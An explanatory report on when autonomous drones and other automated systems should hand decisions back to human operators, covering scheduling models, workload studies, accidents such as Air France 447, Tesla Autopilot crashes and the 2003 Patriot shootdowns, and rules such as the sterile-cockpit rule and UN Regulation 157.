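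An early answer also has to remain valid. At 0 seconds the pilot can only give a conditional order, such as to break off if the drone loses track of its target, and events may make that order obsolete. If they do, the drone has to ask again after the engagement. On these figures, the early request is still worthwhile if the order remains valid a little more than half the time. It would be much less useful if the drone were asking about the identity of an aircraft that had not yet appeared.

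Suppose the drone did not send an early request, and at 30 seconds it confirms that it needs a decision. Waiting for the engagement to end carries a penalty of about 4.8, compared with 10 for interrupting at once. Interrupting at once becomes better if the penalty for a missed deadline is more than about 63.

The drone can also hold the question until 55 seconds and interrupt only if the engagement is still going on. This option has an expected cost of 8.4, which is always lower than the cost of interrupting at once because the interruption may become unnecessary. It is also better than waiting for the engagement to end if the cost of a missed deadline is above about 53. However, it leaves no buffer, since the operator would finish exactly at 90 seconds. Giving her five spare seconds would mean interrupting at 50 seconds, which would raise the expected cost to 9.3.

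### Waiting times with several aircraft

With several drones, a request may also be late because the pilot is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that a drone needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added these delays to an older estimate of how many vehicles one person can control. The older formula is

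FO = NT / IT + 1.

FO, or fan-out, is the number of vehicles. NT, the neglect time, is how long a vehicle can go unattended before its performance drops too far. IT, the interaction time, is how long the person takes to put it right. Cummings and Mitchell changed this to

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1,

where WT is the time a vehicle spends waiting before the person attends to it. It has two parts, the wait in a queue behind other vehicles and the wait caused by lost situation awareness, when a vehicle needs help and the person doesn't realise it. A third delay, the wait during the interaction while the person works out a solution, is already inside IT. If a drone can manage alone for 600 seconds and then needs 60 seconds of attention, the older formula gives 11 drones. An average wait of 60 seconds reduces the answer to 6.

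The waits were measured in an experiment where 12 people, most of them officers or officer trainees, supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. The waits averaged 82 seconds for interaction, 35 for queues and 264 for lost situation awareness. These times don't apply to real missions, since the simulation ran several times faster than real time, but the proportions are informative. Lost awareness made up 63% of the waiting when few plans had to change and 72% when many did.

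Including the waits lowered the estimated capacity by 36% to 67% in the busier missions, depending on how much help the computer gave. The smallest drop, 36%, occurred with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Operators using this version still overlooked aircraft that needed their attention.

The largest fall is more relevant to timing. In that version, the computer searched the schedule for periods when several aircraft would need the operator at once, highlighted those periods and suggested moving an attack to another time. The operators became absorbed in fixing these future conflicts and neglected the present, and long queues built up late in the mission. A forecast of the pilot's busy periods may therefore be more useful to the software that times the requests than to the pilot.

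Only three people used each version, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few. They also present the formula as an upper limit, not a prediction. Still, the trial suggests that a better order of requests would remove only a small part of the delay. Common failures included forgetting to fire, which left an aircraft circling, and letting an aircraft fly into a threat area. A takeover request that the operator noticed might have prevented some of these failures, but a better order of requests would not have helped.

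### Releasing tasks according to recent workload

The fan-out formula treats the time a person needs for a task as fixed. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* too, the user's state changes the cost of an alert but not the time the user takes to deal with it. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, let that time depend on how busy the person has recently been. They track a quantity *x* between 0 and 1 that changes according to

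d*x*/d*t* = (*b* − *x*) / *τ*,

where *b* is 1 while the person is working and 0 while she is idle, and *τ* determines how quickly the effect of past work fades. A task that starts when her state is *x* takes *S*(*x*) seconds. In an earlier experiment of theirs, *S* was U-shaped, so people were slow both when they had been nearly idle and when they had been working almost without a break.

Their rule releases the next task only when the person is idle and *x* is at or below a threshold. Leaving someone idle while tasks are waiting can increase the amount of work that gets done. Suppose a pilot takes 40 seconds per decision when she never pauses and 20 seconds when she has been busy two-thirds of the time. If she rests for 10 seconds after each decision, she completes one every 30 seconds instead of every 40.

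Savla and Frazzoli prove that the queue grows without limit under any release rule if tasks arrive faster than a certain rate, and that the threshold rule keeps the queue bounded at every rate up to that one. They assume that tasks are identical and arrive at regular intervals, and that *S* rises steeply enough at high workload. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019), a survey of such models, reports a later result that a threshold of this kind also maximises the number of tasks completed over time.

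Like McFarlane's count of diplomats, the rule has no deadline. If *τ* is 100 seconds, the threshold is 0.6 and a hard engagement has raised the pilot's level to 0.9, she must be idle for 41 seconds before the software releases a task. In the opening case, the drone would have lost its shot by then. The rule better suits routine work, such as reviewing images between engagements, where throughput matters more than any single answer.

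The U shape also means that the pilot may be slow to take up a question after an hour of quiet cruising, even though she is free. *Scheduling a Human Channel* (2018) deals with this by choosing work and rest periods that keep the operator's utilisation between a lower and an upper limit.

Designers face a similar choice about when software should return work it has taken over. Rusnock (2013), in *Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling And Evaluation Of Adaptive Automation*, simulated an operator who watched for threats in reports from several uncrewed vehicles. Ending the automation after a set duration improved the operator's workload more, while ending it when workload crossed a threshold was better for situation awareness. This partly fills the gap left by the military experiments, but only for one simulated scenario.

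### Ranking requests from several aircraft

If two drones need the pilot at the same moment, the software also has to choose between them. Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, with delivery robots that sometimes get stuck until an operator helps. Each robot moves between states with known probabilities and receives a penalty at every step until it reaches its goal. In principle a computer could work out the best assignment for every combination of states, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of robots.

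One method treats the choice of which robot an operator should help as a restless bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a gambler chooses between slot machines. The problem is restless when the machines not being played also keep changing, as a drone does while its pilot attends to something else. For each robot separately, the method applies a hypothetical penalty to every step of the operator's time. The robot's Whittle index is the penalty at which helping it now and leaving it alone are equally good, and the operator helps the robot with the highest index.

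In the simplest case, suppose that helping one drone would save 12 units and take three steps, while helping another would save 10 and take two. Helping the first is worthwhile at a charge of up to 4 per step, and helping the second at up to 5, so the second goes first even though helping it saves less in total. This ranking only makes sense if raising the charge never turns a robot that should wait into one that needs help. Dahiya and colleagues prove conditions that guarantee this, and in their random tests it held in at least 94% of cases.

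All the performance results come from simulation. With up to four robots and two operators, where the best possible policy could be calculated, the index policy performed at most 13% worse. On larger problems it beat the simpler rules. The reactive rule, which sends an operator only to robots that are already stuck, did worst. The index policy can send help to a robot that is likely to get stuck soon, which is also why the early request did well in the worked example.

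The ranking can be computed fast enough for combat. With one operator and nine robots, it took less than two microseconds, while a rule that looked two steps ahead took 4.8 seconds. But in the model, the operator can switch robots at every step without penalty. The interruption experiments suggest that a pilot who followed the ranking exactly would repeatedly lose her place.

A planner who knows in advance how long every task will take can schedule the operator's help ahead of time instead of only ranking requests as they arise. In *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams*, Cai, Dahiya and colleagues (2022) give each robot a fixed list of tasks. Each task has one completion time for the robot working alone and another, shorter or equal, for working with the operator. The aim is to choose which tasks the operator joins, and in what order, so that the last robot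 finishes as early as possible. A robot scheduled for help waits if the operator is busy, and the operator waits if the robot has not arrived.

Cai and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their exact method took about 8 seconds for two robots with eight tasks each and 296 seconds for three robots with 15. Their faster, approximate method adds help for whichever robot would finish last, then finds and removes tasks in the schedule that block further improvement. It did better than other simple methods in their simulations.

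Mission planners could use such a schedule before take-off to stop two drones from reaching difficult stages at the same time, but like any fixed schedule, it can't allow for surprises. Its objective, finishing the whole mission as early as possible, also doesn't quite suit a pilot, because the plan that finishes earliest may leave the pilot no time for an urgent identification.

### When a drone can keep looking for the answer

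In the robot models, a stuck robot can't recover without help. A drone that has lost track of its target, however, could keep trying to identify it and might succeed before the pilot answers. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) includes this possibility in a model of AI agents that do office tasks for one person.

In one model, each agent lacks one piece of information. In every period it can search for the information, work on other parts of the task, or wait, and at some point it can send the operator a question. The operator is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. If a search succeeds before the operator answers, the agent withdraws its question. Each period of delay, each search, each question sent and each answer adds a penalty, and the objective is to minimize the expected total.

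An agent with other useful work can be better off asking sooner, because the person can answer while it works, whereas a search would take time away from that work. In one example, adding one unit of other work raises from 50% to 75% the chance that the person has to answer. The option to withdraw a question can have the same effect. It lowers the penalty for asking early, so the best policy sends more early questions even as the total penalty falls. A drone that rarely asks its pilot questions is therefore not necessarily reducing the pilot's burden.

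Wang, Liu and Wang also use a three-task example to prove that no score calculated separately for each task always picks the right question to answer first.

| Task | Cost per period of delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the operator should answer A, which is urgent. If C is also waiting, the operator should answer B first, because A will probably be resolved without help in the meantime, leaving the operator free for C.

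This result concerns a different model, but it applies to rankings of the same general kind as the Whittle index. In the example, it has little practical effect. Always answering B before A would do 0.6% worse than the best choice when there are two tasks, and no worse when there are three. An imperfect ranking may be good enough for a pilot with a few drones.

The paper's own method adds up how much each pair of tasks delay each other by sharing one person. It is provably optimal when at most two questions remain unresolved, and provably within a factor of two of the optimum when no search can still succeed. In 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, it was on average 0.07% worse than the optimum.

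Another test applied the method to language-model agents that had to choose suppliers, with a script answering their questions in place of a human. When the simulated person was rarely available and searching was expensive, the method cost on average 11.2% less than one that ignored the other agents. This saving varied widely, and each setting had only ten sets of tasks.

The model doesn't cover critical windows. The person in it is available or unavailable at random, always takes one period to answer and is never wrong. The penalty for asking a question is the same at any time, so nothing in the model discourages asking in the last seconds before a weapon release. The model also doesn't suggest sending questions in batches. *Calm Agent* (2026), a design paper on AI agents, considers batching as a way to reduce interruptions but notes that it may delay an urgent decision. McFarlane's scheduled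 switches delayed his matches in much the same way.

### How far the assumptions hold

These models cover different parts of the pilot's problem, and the parts don't fit together easily.

| Model | Deadline | What the software knows about future needs | Effect of workload on the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvitz and colleagues | Possible in the general version, replaced by a steady loss for email | Probabilities for urgency and for when the user will look | Changes the cost of an alert |
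| Savla and Frazzoli | None | Tasks arrive at regular intervals | Changes the time per task |
| Dahiya and colleagues | None, only a cost per step | Exact probabilities | None |
| Cai and colleagues | None, only a finishing time to minimise | Exact task times | None |
| Wang, Liu and Wang | None, only a cost per period | Exact probabilities | None |

A handback during an engagement involves both a hard deadline and an operator who slows down under load. None of the scheduling models in the table includes both. The worked example does, but only for one drone and one question.

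The best choice is also sensitive to the deadline. On average, the engagement ends at 65 seconds and the decision takes another 15, which leaves 10 seconds before the deadline at 90. If the real deadline is 80 seconds, that margin disappears and the penalty for waiting rises from 4.8 to 15. Interrupting at once, with a penalty of 10, would then be better. The same happens if the pilot needs 25 seconds instead of 15 because the situation changed during the wait.

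An uncertain deadline does less harm if the software accounts for the uncertainty. Suppose the deadline is normally distributed around 90 seconds with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. The penalty is then about 7.2 for waiting and about 12 for interrupting at 40 seconds, so waiting is still better. However, a hostile pilot partly controls the deadline and may deliberately shorten it, which a distribution fitted to past missions would not capture.

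The drone's forecast of its own needs can be fairly rough for a single decision. In the example, any forecast above 21% leads to the same early request, so a forecast of 40% when the true figure is 25% still produces the right decision. But if the forecast is 40% and the true figure is 5%, only one in 20 of the early questions the pilot answers will matter. She may then stop taking them seriously, and the fixed cost of 1 doesn't account for that.

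Wang, Liu and Wang tested their method on 144 of the synthetic cases with wrong estimates of the person's availability and of the chance that a search would succeed. The average excess over the optimal cost rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, but the worst single case rose from 1.76% to 10.26%. That worst case came from underestimating how often the person was available, and under that error the simpler method that ignored the other agents did better on average than theirs. A small average loss over many office tasks offers little reassurance for a weapons engagement, where a single bad case may matter more than the average. The tests also left out errors in urgency, which may be the hardest quantity for a drone to judge.

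Workload sensors have the faults described in the military studies, and the models also need an estimate of how much harm an interruption would do. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of research on phone notifications, describes work by Rosenthal and others in which this harm varied from one user to another, so a single setting would not suit everyone. Rusnock's study gives some support to estimating workload from a model of the task. Such estimates agreed closely with people's own ratings of their workload and predicted workload better than many physiological measures did. These results do not validate estimates of the harm an interruption would do.

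Once the drone in the example has confirmed its need, it can either wait for the end of the engagement or interrupt at the last workable moment. The choice depends only on how bad missing the deadline is relative to disturbing the pilot, so designers do not need an exact value for either harm. The drone should interrupt if missing the deadline is more than about 5.3 times as bad as disturbing the pilot. Commanders could set that ratio for each kind of mission before take-off, although they would have to weigh a lost shot, or an attack on somebody else, against a greater risk to the pilot's life.

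## Accidents and flight tests in which a person had to take over

In some of the best-documented accidents, the machine stopped without warning or never requested help, although the scheduling models assume that it can time its requests for help. Investigators have reconstructed these events from flight recorders, vehicle logs and witness statements, with some parts timed to the second.

### Air France 447

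On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigators, the BEA, traces the crash to a failure of the airspeed readings at about 35,000 feet.

The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes before the failure. The two co-pilots expected turbulence. They had warned the cabin crew, turned 12 degrees left, slowed slightly and switched on the engine de-icing, so they were following the flight closely but had little to do by hand. Then ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic thrust did too. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air too steeply to hold the aircraft up.

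| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts to roll right; the left airspeed display soon drops from about 275 knots to 60 | One co-pilot takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 11 | Climbing, with the nose rising towards 11 degrees | The other co-pilot notices that the airspeeds have gone |
| 13–20 | Shows several failure messages | He reads them out in no clear order, then asks for a descent |
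| 31 | The left airspeed reading recovers, at 223 knots | They are still trying to work out what has failed |
| 42 | Nose about 6 degrees up, not stalled | One of them reduces thrust |
| 46 | A stall warning begins and lasts 54 seconds | The co-pilot applies full thrust and raises the nose; his colleague keeps calling the captain |
| 97 | Falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | The captain returns |
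| 263 | Hits the sea | |

The fault that caused the handback also caused a workload peak afterwards. One pilot had to steady the aircraft while trying to understand why it was rolling and climbing. The other worked through the messages, none of which indicated that the airspeed was unreliable. A separate warning tone sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. Neither pilot ever mentioned the stall warning, and BEA could not rule out that they failed to recognise it in the noise. Yet the handback would have looked well timed if judged by the crew's workload just beforehand, and successful if judged by takeover time, because the co-pilot took the controls almost immediately.

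They had some time. The aircraft had still not stalled after 42 seconds, and even nine seconds into the long stall warning, lowering the nose would have brought it back within its limits. But the second co-pilot divided his attention. He spent about twelve seconds correcting his colleague's flying, saw the nose come down a little, probably thought that was enough, and went back to working on the fault. He then switched the source of his colleague's airspeed reading just as the original source was about to recover, which prolonged the failure on that display.

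The captain returned at an even worse moment, after the aircraft had already stalled. He had to make sense of the instruments while two colleagues talked over the alarms. Shortly after he came in, the airspeed readings became invalid again and the stall warning stopped. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, the readings and the warning both returned, so the correct action could easily have seemed to make things worse.

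Training also contributed, because both co-pilots had practised an airspeed failure in a simulator some months earlier, but without the flood of messages. The flight director, a display that shows suggested pitch and roll, probably had an influence too. It disappeared, came back, and at times showed commands to raise the nose.

Without a reliable airspeed, the autopilot could hardly have delayed the handoff until a better moment. Designers had more control over what information the pilots received at the handoff, and could have provided, for example, a single message that the airspeed readings had failed. The fighter pilot in the opening case would similarly benefit if the drone's request included only the two merged tracks. Unlike the Air France crew, she is under attack, but she doesn't have to keep the drone in the air herself.

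### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it the whole time. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, examined 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022).

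That is an average, so some drivers may have had longer, but it is shorter than nearly all the average takeover times in the driving studies. A driver who starts to react only then can do almost nothing.

The late disconnection probably wasn't the main problem, though. Where video was available, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact, enough time for a car at 110 km/h to cover about 240 metres. In the eleven crashes for which NHTSA had more detailed data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Nine of the cars gave no alert about the driver's attention until the last minute before impact, and four of those gave none at all. Autopilot used hands on the wheel as a sign of attention, which was unreliable in these crashes. The drivers weren't busy either, so the seconds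 before impact were critical but not a workload peak.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 reported crashes up to August 2023. In 211 of them, 13 of which were fatal, the front of the car hit something in its path. For 109 of these, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. That time was at least five seconds in 59 crashes and less than two seconds in only eight. In 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

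Another 111 crashes involved a transfer of control that the driver may not have noticed. The driver turned the wheel hard enough to switch off the automatic steering, but the cruise control maintained the car's speed. NHTSA analysed 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. A fighter pilot could similarly miss a transfer if an accidental touch on a control cancelled part of a drone's automation without a clear signal.

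In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks on driver attention and make it clearer which functions were on. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the recall had worked after 20 more crashes in cars with the new software (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Tesla had updated 98.8% of the cars by January 2026 (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, 2026), but this figure does not show whether drivers now pay more attention.

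### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In each case, the machine classified a radar track as a missile, and the crew had to judge whether to let the shot go ahead. The machine did not pass a task to the crew, so these were not handbacks, but they are still useful cases because the crews made that judgement under time pressure in a weapons engagement.

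On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew interrogated the aircraft's identification transponder, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide. That is about four times as long as the 15 seconds that Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan said a Patriot operator generally has to veto.

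The British board of inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. But the crew believed a missile was about to hit them, and the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system. If the track had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them. The drone faces the same trade-off when it defers a question, but here the crew had to decide whether to wait.

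The crew also had little information they could use to question the classification. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded one set of identification codes. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit, and the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder failure, while the Ministry of Defence listed that failure as one of eight contributory factors.

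Commanders then kept the launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until somebody had taken a second look, Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars*. Hawley is an Army psychologist who led an assessment of the shootdowns. On 2 April, he writes, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

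The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different account, based on a summary by Central Command. Two batteries and the command centre each mistook the aircraft for a missile, their agreement made them more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley says that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, while a Central Command spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted. These statements could both be true if commanders rejected the recommendation, but the two accounts of the launch are harder to reconcile.

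If Hawley is right, the pause failed because the officer who ended it didn't know, or had forgotten, what would happen next. The same could happen with a deferred request. A pilot who returns to a drone's request after an evasive maneuver needs to see whether her answer will only resume tracking or also release a weapon.

### A test pilot's intervention

In September 2026, War on the Rocks published a test pilot's account of supervising one of the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft. On the autonomy software's first flight in one of these aircraft, it had to hold a set altitude and speed and choose which way to turn to stay inside an area on the map. It made what the pilot calls an inappropriate turn, and the pilot ordered the aircraft onto a preplanned heading to reduce the risk of a collision.

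The pilot took over after noticing the turn, without a request from the aircraft, so the timing depended entirely on the pilot's attention. The conditions were favourable, since overriding the software was the pilot's job that day and an expert was on call. The pilot notes that combat missions won't have such controlled conditions. The account shows that a pilot could correct a simple error in a test, but not how quickly a busy pilot would do so, because it gives no response times and nobody was attacking.

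The pilot's main concern is that a surprising action may be correct. Autonomous software can produce solutions its operator did not expect, such as cutting a corner of a patrol route to cover more ground. The operator then has to judge whether the drone's action is a good solution or an error. That judgement adds to *r*, the time needed to understand the situation, and it may be the hardest part during an evasion.

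The essay proposes a manual that rates how hard each task is for the software, expresses the risk as a probability and includes the operator's available attention as an input. Suppose, using invented figures, that a drone makes a dangerous turn on one patrol in 100. A pilot who is free catches 95% of such turns in time, and a pilot in an engagement catches half. An uncorrected turn then happens on one patrol in 2,000 with the free pilot and one in 200 with the pilot in an engagement, although the drone is equally reliable in both cases.

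Commanders could use such a calculation to restrict a drone to easier tasks while its pilot is fighting, which would reduce the need to interrupt her. They would first have to measure how many errors busy pilots catch, because the result depends heavily on that number.

### What a single case leaves open

Investigators usually start with a crash and work backwards. They can show in detail how a transfer goes wrong, but they see few of the transfers that go well. The Patriot figures have this limitation. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts two friendly aircraft among the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18%. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, set the engagements against about 41,000 coalition flights. Two losses in 41,000 flights is about 0.005%. Neither percentage measures how often crews judge wrongly under time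 pressure, because that would require a count of every time they had to judge a doubtful track.

Tesla's records have a similar gap. The company mostly learns of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police report. A review of crashes also leaves out every driver who took over in time to avoid one.

Isolating timing as the cause is just as hard. BEA studied other flights that lost their airspeed readings in cruise. Those crews didn't apply the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed either, and many doubted the stall warning, yet they survived. A sudden handback with failed instruments is evidently not enough to cause a crash, so something else must have contributed to the loss of Flight 447. For the Patriot incidents, the Defense Science Board wrote that there was often too little data to identify the exact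 causes.

A case also doesn't usually show what would have happened at another moment. If the probes had iced up 20 minutes earlier, the captain of Flight 447 would still have been in his seat. He might have recognised the failure at once or been confused by the same messages. The Tornado board could say more because it knew the software's criteria and the aircraft's planned route, and could predict how the classification would change within seconds. People's attention is much less predictable, so to estimate the effect of timing on a crew, researchers would have to give many crews the same failure in a simulator, at randomly chosen moments, and compare how they coped.

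## Operating rules and fallback behaviour that avoid handbacks at critical moments

Regulators and aircraft designers already have rules that keep interruptions out of dangerous moments, and did not wait for experiments of that kind to make them. They also give machines fallback actions for when nobody responds. Most of these rules come from civil aviation and road traffic, where nobody is trying to defeat them.

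### Quiet periods on the flight deck

An airliner's warning system can detect many faults that don't matter during takeoff. US certification rule 25.1322 requires designers to prevent alerts that are inappropriate or unnecessary in a particular phase of operation. The Airbus A320 divides a flight into ten phases, and each alert has its own list of phases in which the system suppresses it. For many minor faults, the system suppresses alerts from 80 knots on the takeoff run until 1,500 feet, and again from 800 feet on the approach until the aircraft has slowed to 80 knots on the runway. It delays an alert about a galley fan until the end of that period, and shows it only if the fan is still broken, but it gives an engine fire warning without waiting.

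Each of these periods lasts roughly a minute, so the designers could decide years before the flight whether each fault could wait that long, without measuring anyone's workload. A drone's designers could sort its routine reports in the same way, but they could not promise a short wait, because an air battle has no fixed length.

The Federal Aviation Administration issued *Elimination of Duties and Activities of Flight Crewmembers* (1981) after reviewing a series of accidents in which non-essential conversations and activities had distracted crews, according to SKYbrary's *Sterile Flight Deck*. Under this rule, which pilots call the sterile-cockpit rule, airlines may not require and crews may not perform any duty during a critical phase of flight unless it is needed to operate the aircraft safely. The rule also bans activities that could distract a crew member, such as eating meals, non-essential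 conversation and reading unrelated publications (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022).

The eCFR, the online edition of the regulations, defines the critical phases as all ground operations that involve taxi, takeoff and landing, and all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. The 10,000-foot limit is a crude measure of workload, since a crew at 12,000 feet among thunderstorms may be much busier than one descending through 9,000 feet on a clear day. But both pilots can always tell from the altimeter whether the rule applies, and adaptive automation often lacks that predictability.

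A fighter squadron could not copy the rule unchanged. In the opening case, the drone's question has nothing to do with the safe operation of the pilot's own aircraft, so a literal version would block the question for the whole engagement, even if the hostile aircraft was about to fire at somebody else. A combat version has to be based on how long a message can wait as well as whether it is essential.

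### Notice to a driver, and a stop if nobody answers

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane on a motorway without the driver's supervision. Unlike the flight-deck rules, it sets out the whole sequence of a handback. When the driver has to take over, the car issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. It must escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't take over, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand started. After a severe failure of the car or the system, it may begin the manoeuvre immediately. During the manoeuvre the car slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

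Ten seconds is slightly more than the average takeover time and buffer in the driving experiments combined, so the rule fits that evidence fairly well. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the car has to request a takeover early enough to wait ten seconds and still stop before reaching it if the driver doesn't respond. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the amended regulation permits, the car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs another 160 to stop, so it has to make the request at least 520 metres ahead, or about 19 seconds before it comes to a halt.

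This adds a term to the earlier inequality. If the fallback takes *f* seconds and has to be complete by the deadline *T*, then deferring the request by *d* works only when

*T* − *d* ≥ *r* + *a* + *f*,

where *r* and *a* are still the times the person needs to understand and to act. Suppose the drone in the opening case has to be clear of the hostile aircraft by the 40th second, and getting clear takes it five seconds. The pilot must then answer by the 35th second, and the request has to reach her by the 20th instead of the 25th. A designer who forgets the fallback gives the machine permission to wait until it is too late for either of them to do anything safe.

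The regulation requires the car to monitor whether the driver is available while the system is driving, and to suspend films and other entertainment on its own screens as soon as it issues a demand. It doesn't require the car to look for a good moment within the notice period. Interrupting the competing task is easy to justify when that task is a film, but a drone can't justifiably switch off a missile that is competing for its operator's attention.

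### Flying without a link

An uncrewed aircraft can lose contact with its operator at any moment, so its crew has to plan for it. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's definition of a lost link, the aircraft then performs a predictable or planned manoeuvre. Typically, it climbs to a set height, flies to a set point and circles there while the equipment tries to reconnect. If reconnection fails, it lands or comes down somewhere harmless. In US airspace, the aircraft can also transmit the code 7400 to alert air traffic controllers that nobody is steering it.

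When controllers and the operator know the aircraft's lost-link plan, controllers can move other aircraft out of the way, and the operator knows where to look when the link returns. Both advantages disappear if the aircraft doesn't follow the plan. In August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link over Maryland. Because of a software fault, it flew about 23 miles towards Washington instead of returning to base as planned, before its operators regained control.

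A lost-link plan also goes out of date. A circling point that was safe at takeoff may be within range of a missile battery an hour later, so crews on long missions have to revise the plan as they go. This adds to their work, but they can do it in a quiet period. Most important for handbacks, the operator has nothing to accept when the link fails, because she chose the aircraft's response earlier, when she had time to think.

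### Auto-GCAS: taking control at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, takes control from the pilot in an emergency, the reverse of the usual handoff. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16 fighters in 2014 and later added it to the F-35. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

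The system is meant to save pilots who have passed out, become disoriented or fixed their attention on a target. The developers ranked three aims in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because a system that pulled up during an ordinary low-level attack could kill the pilot, or might lead her to switch it off. The developers therefore set it to trigger only after an alert pilot would have pulled up, and the pilot can override the manoeuvre.

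By 2021, the system had saved at least ten pilots. In a recording that the Air Force released in 2016, a student blacks out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft recovers from its dive by itself while his instructor shouts at him to pull up. Such counts are more trustworthy than most claims about automation because the recorded flight path shows where the aircraft was heading. The counts don't measure how often the system interfered unnecessarily, which matters just as much given the order of the aims.

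Auto-GCAS can wait until the last moment because it needs no input from the pilot. It has to allow time only for its own manoeuvre, with no *r* or *a*. A drone that must ask a question can't wait as long, because it has to leave someone enough time to answer. The pilot's intent is also never in doubt with Auto-GCAS, since no pilot wants to hit the ground, and the ground doesn't manoeuvre. When a drone meets an unidentified aircraft, its operator's intent may be unclear, and the aircraft may manoeuvre deceptively.

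The way it returns control is easier to copy. The pilot gets back an aircraft with level wings and a rising nose, which is one of the simplest situations to take over from. A drone could likewise get into a steady, safe position before it hands over control, if the enemy allows it.

### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The American policy on autonomous weapons is much less exact about time. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers armed drones but not unarmed ones. It requires designers to ensure that people can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when these weapons use force, but it doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every shot. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Most such systems need approval from senior officials before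 development and again before fielding.

Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official saying that a human operator "has always been in the loop" under the directive. The 2023 text doesn't contain the phrase, and its approval process would have little purpose if every weapon needed an operator for every engagement.

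One provision comes close to a rule on handbacks. It requires a weapon to complete its engagement within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If the weapon can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before it continues. In the opening case, the drone can no longer tell which aircraft the pilot approved, so it would presumably have to stop or ask her. The provision leaves that choice to the designers. It doesn't specify how soon the drone should ask, how long it should wait, or what it should do if she never replies, except that it may not continue the engagement. It is also unclear whether following the two aircraft with the weapon locked counts as continuing. If it does, the drone could not keep following them while it waited for her reply.

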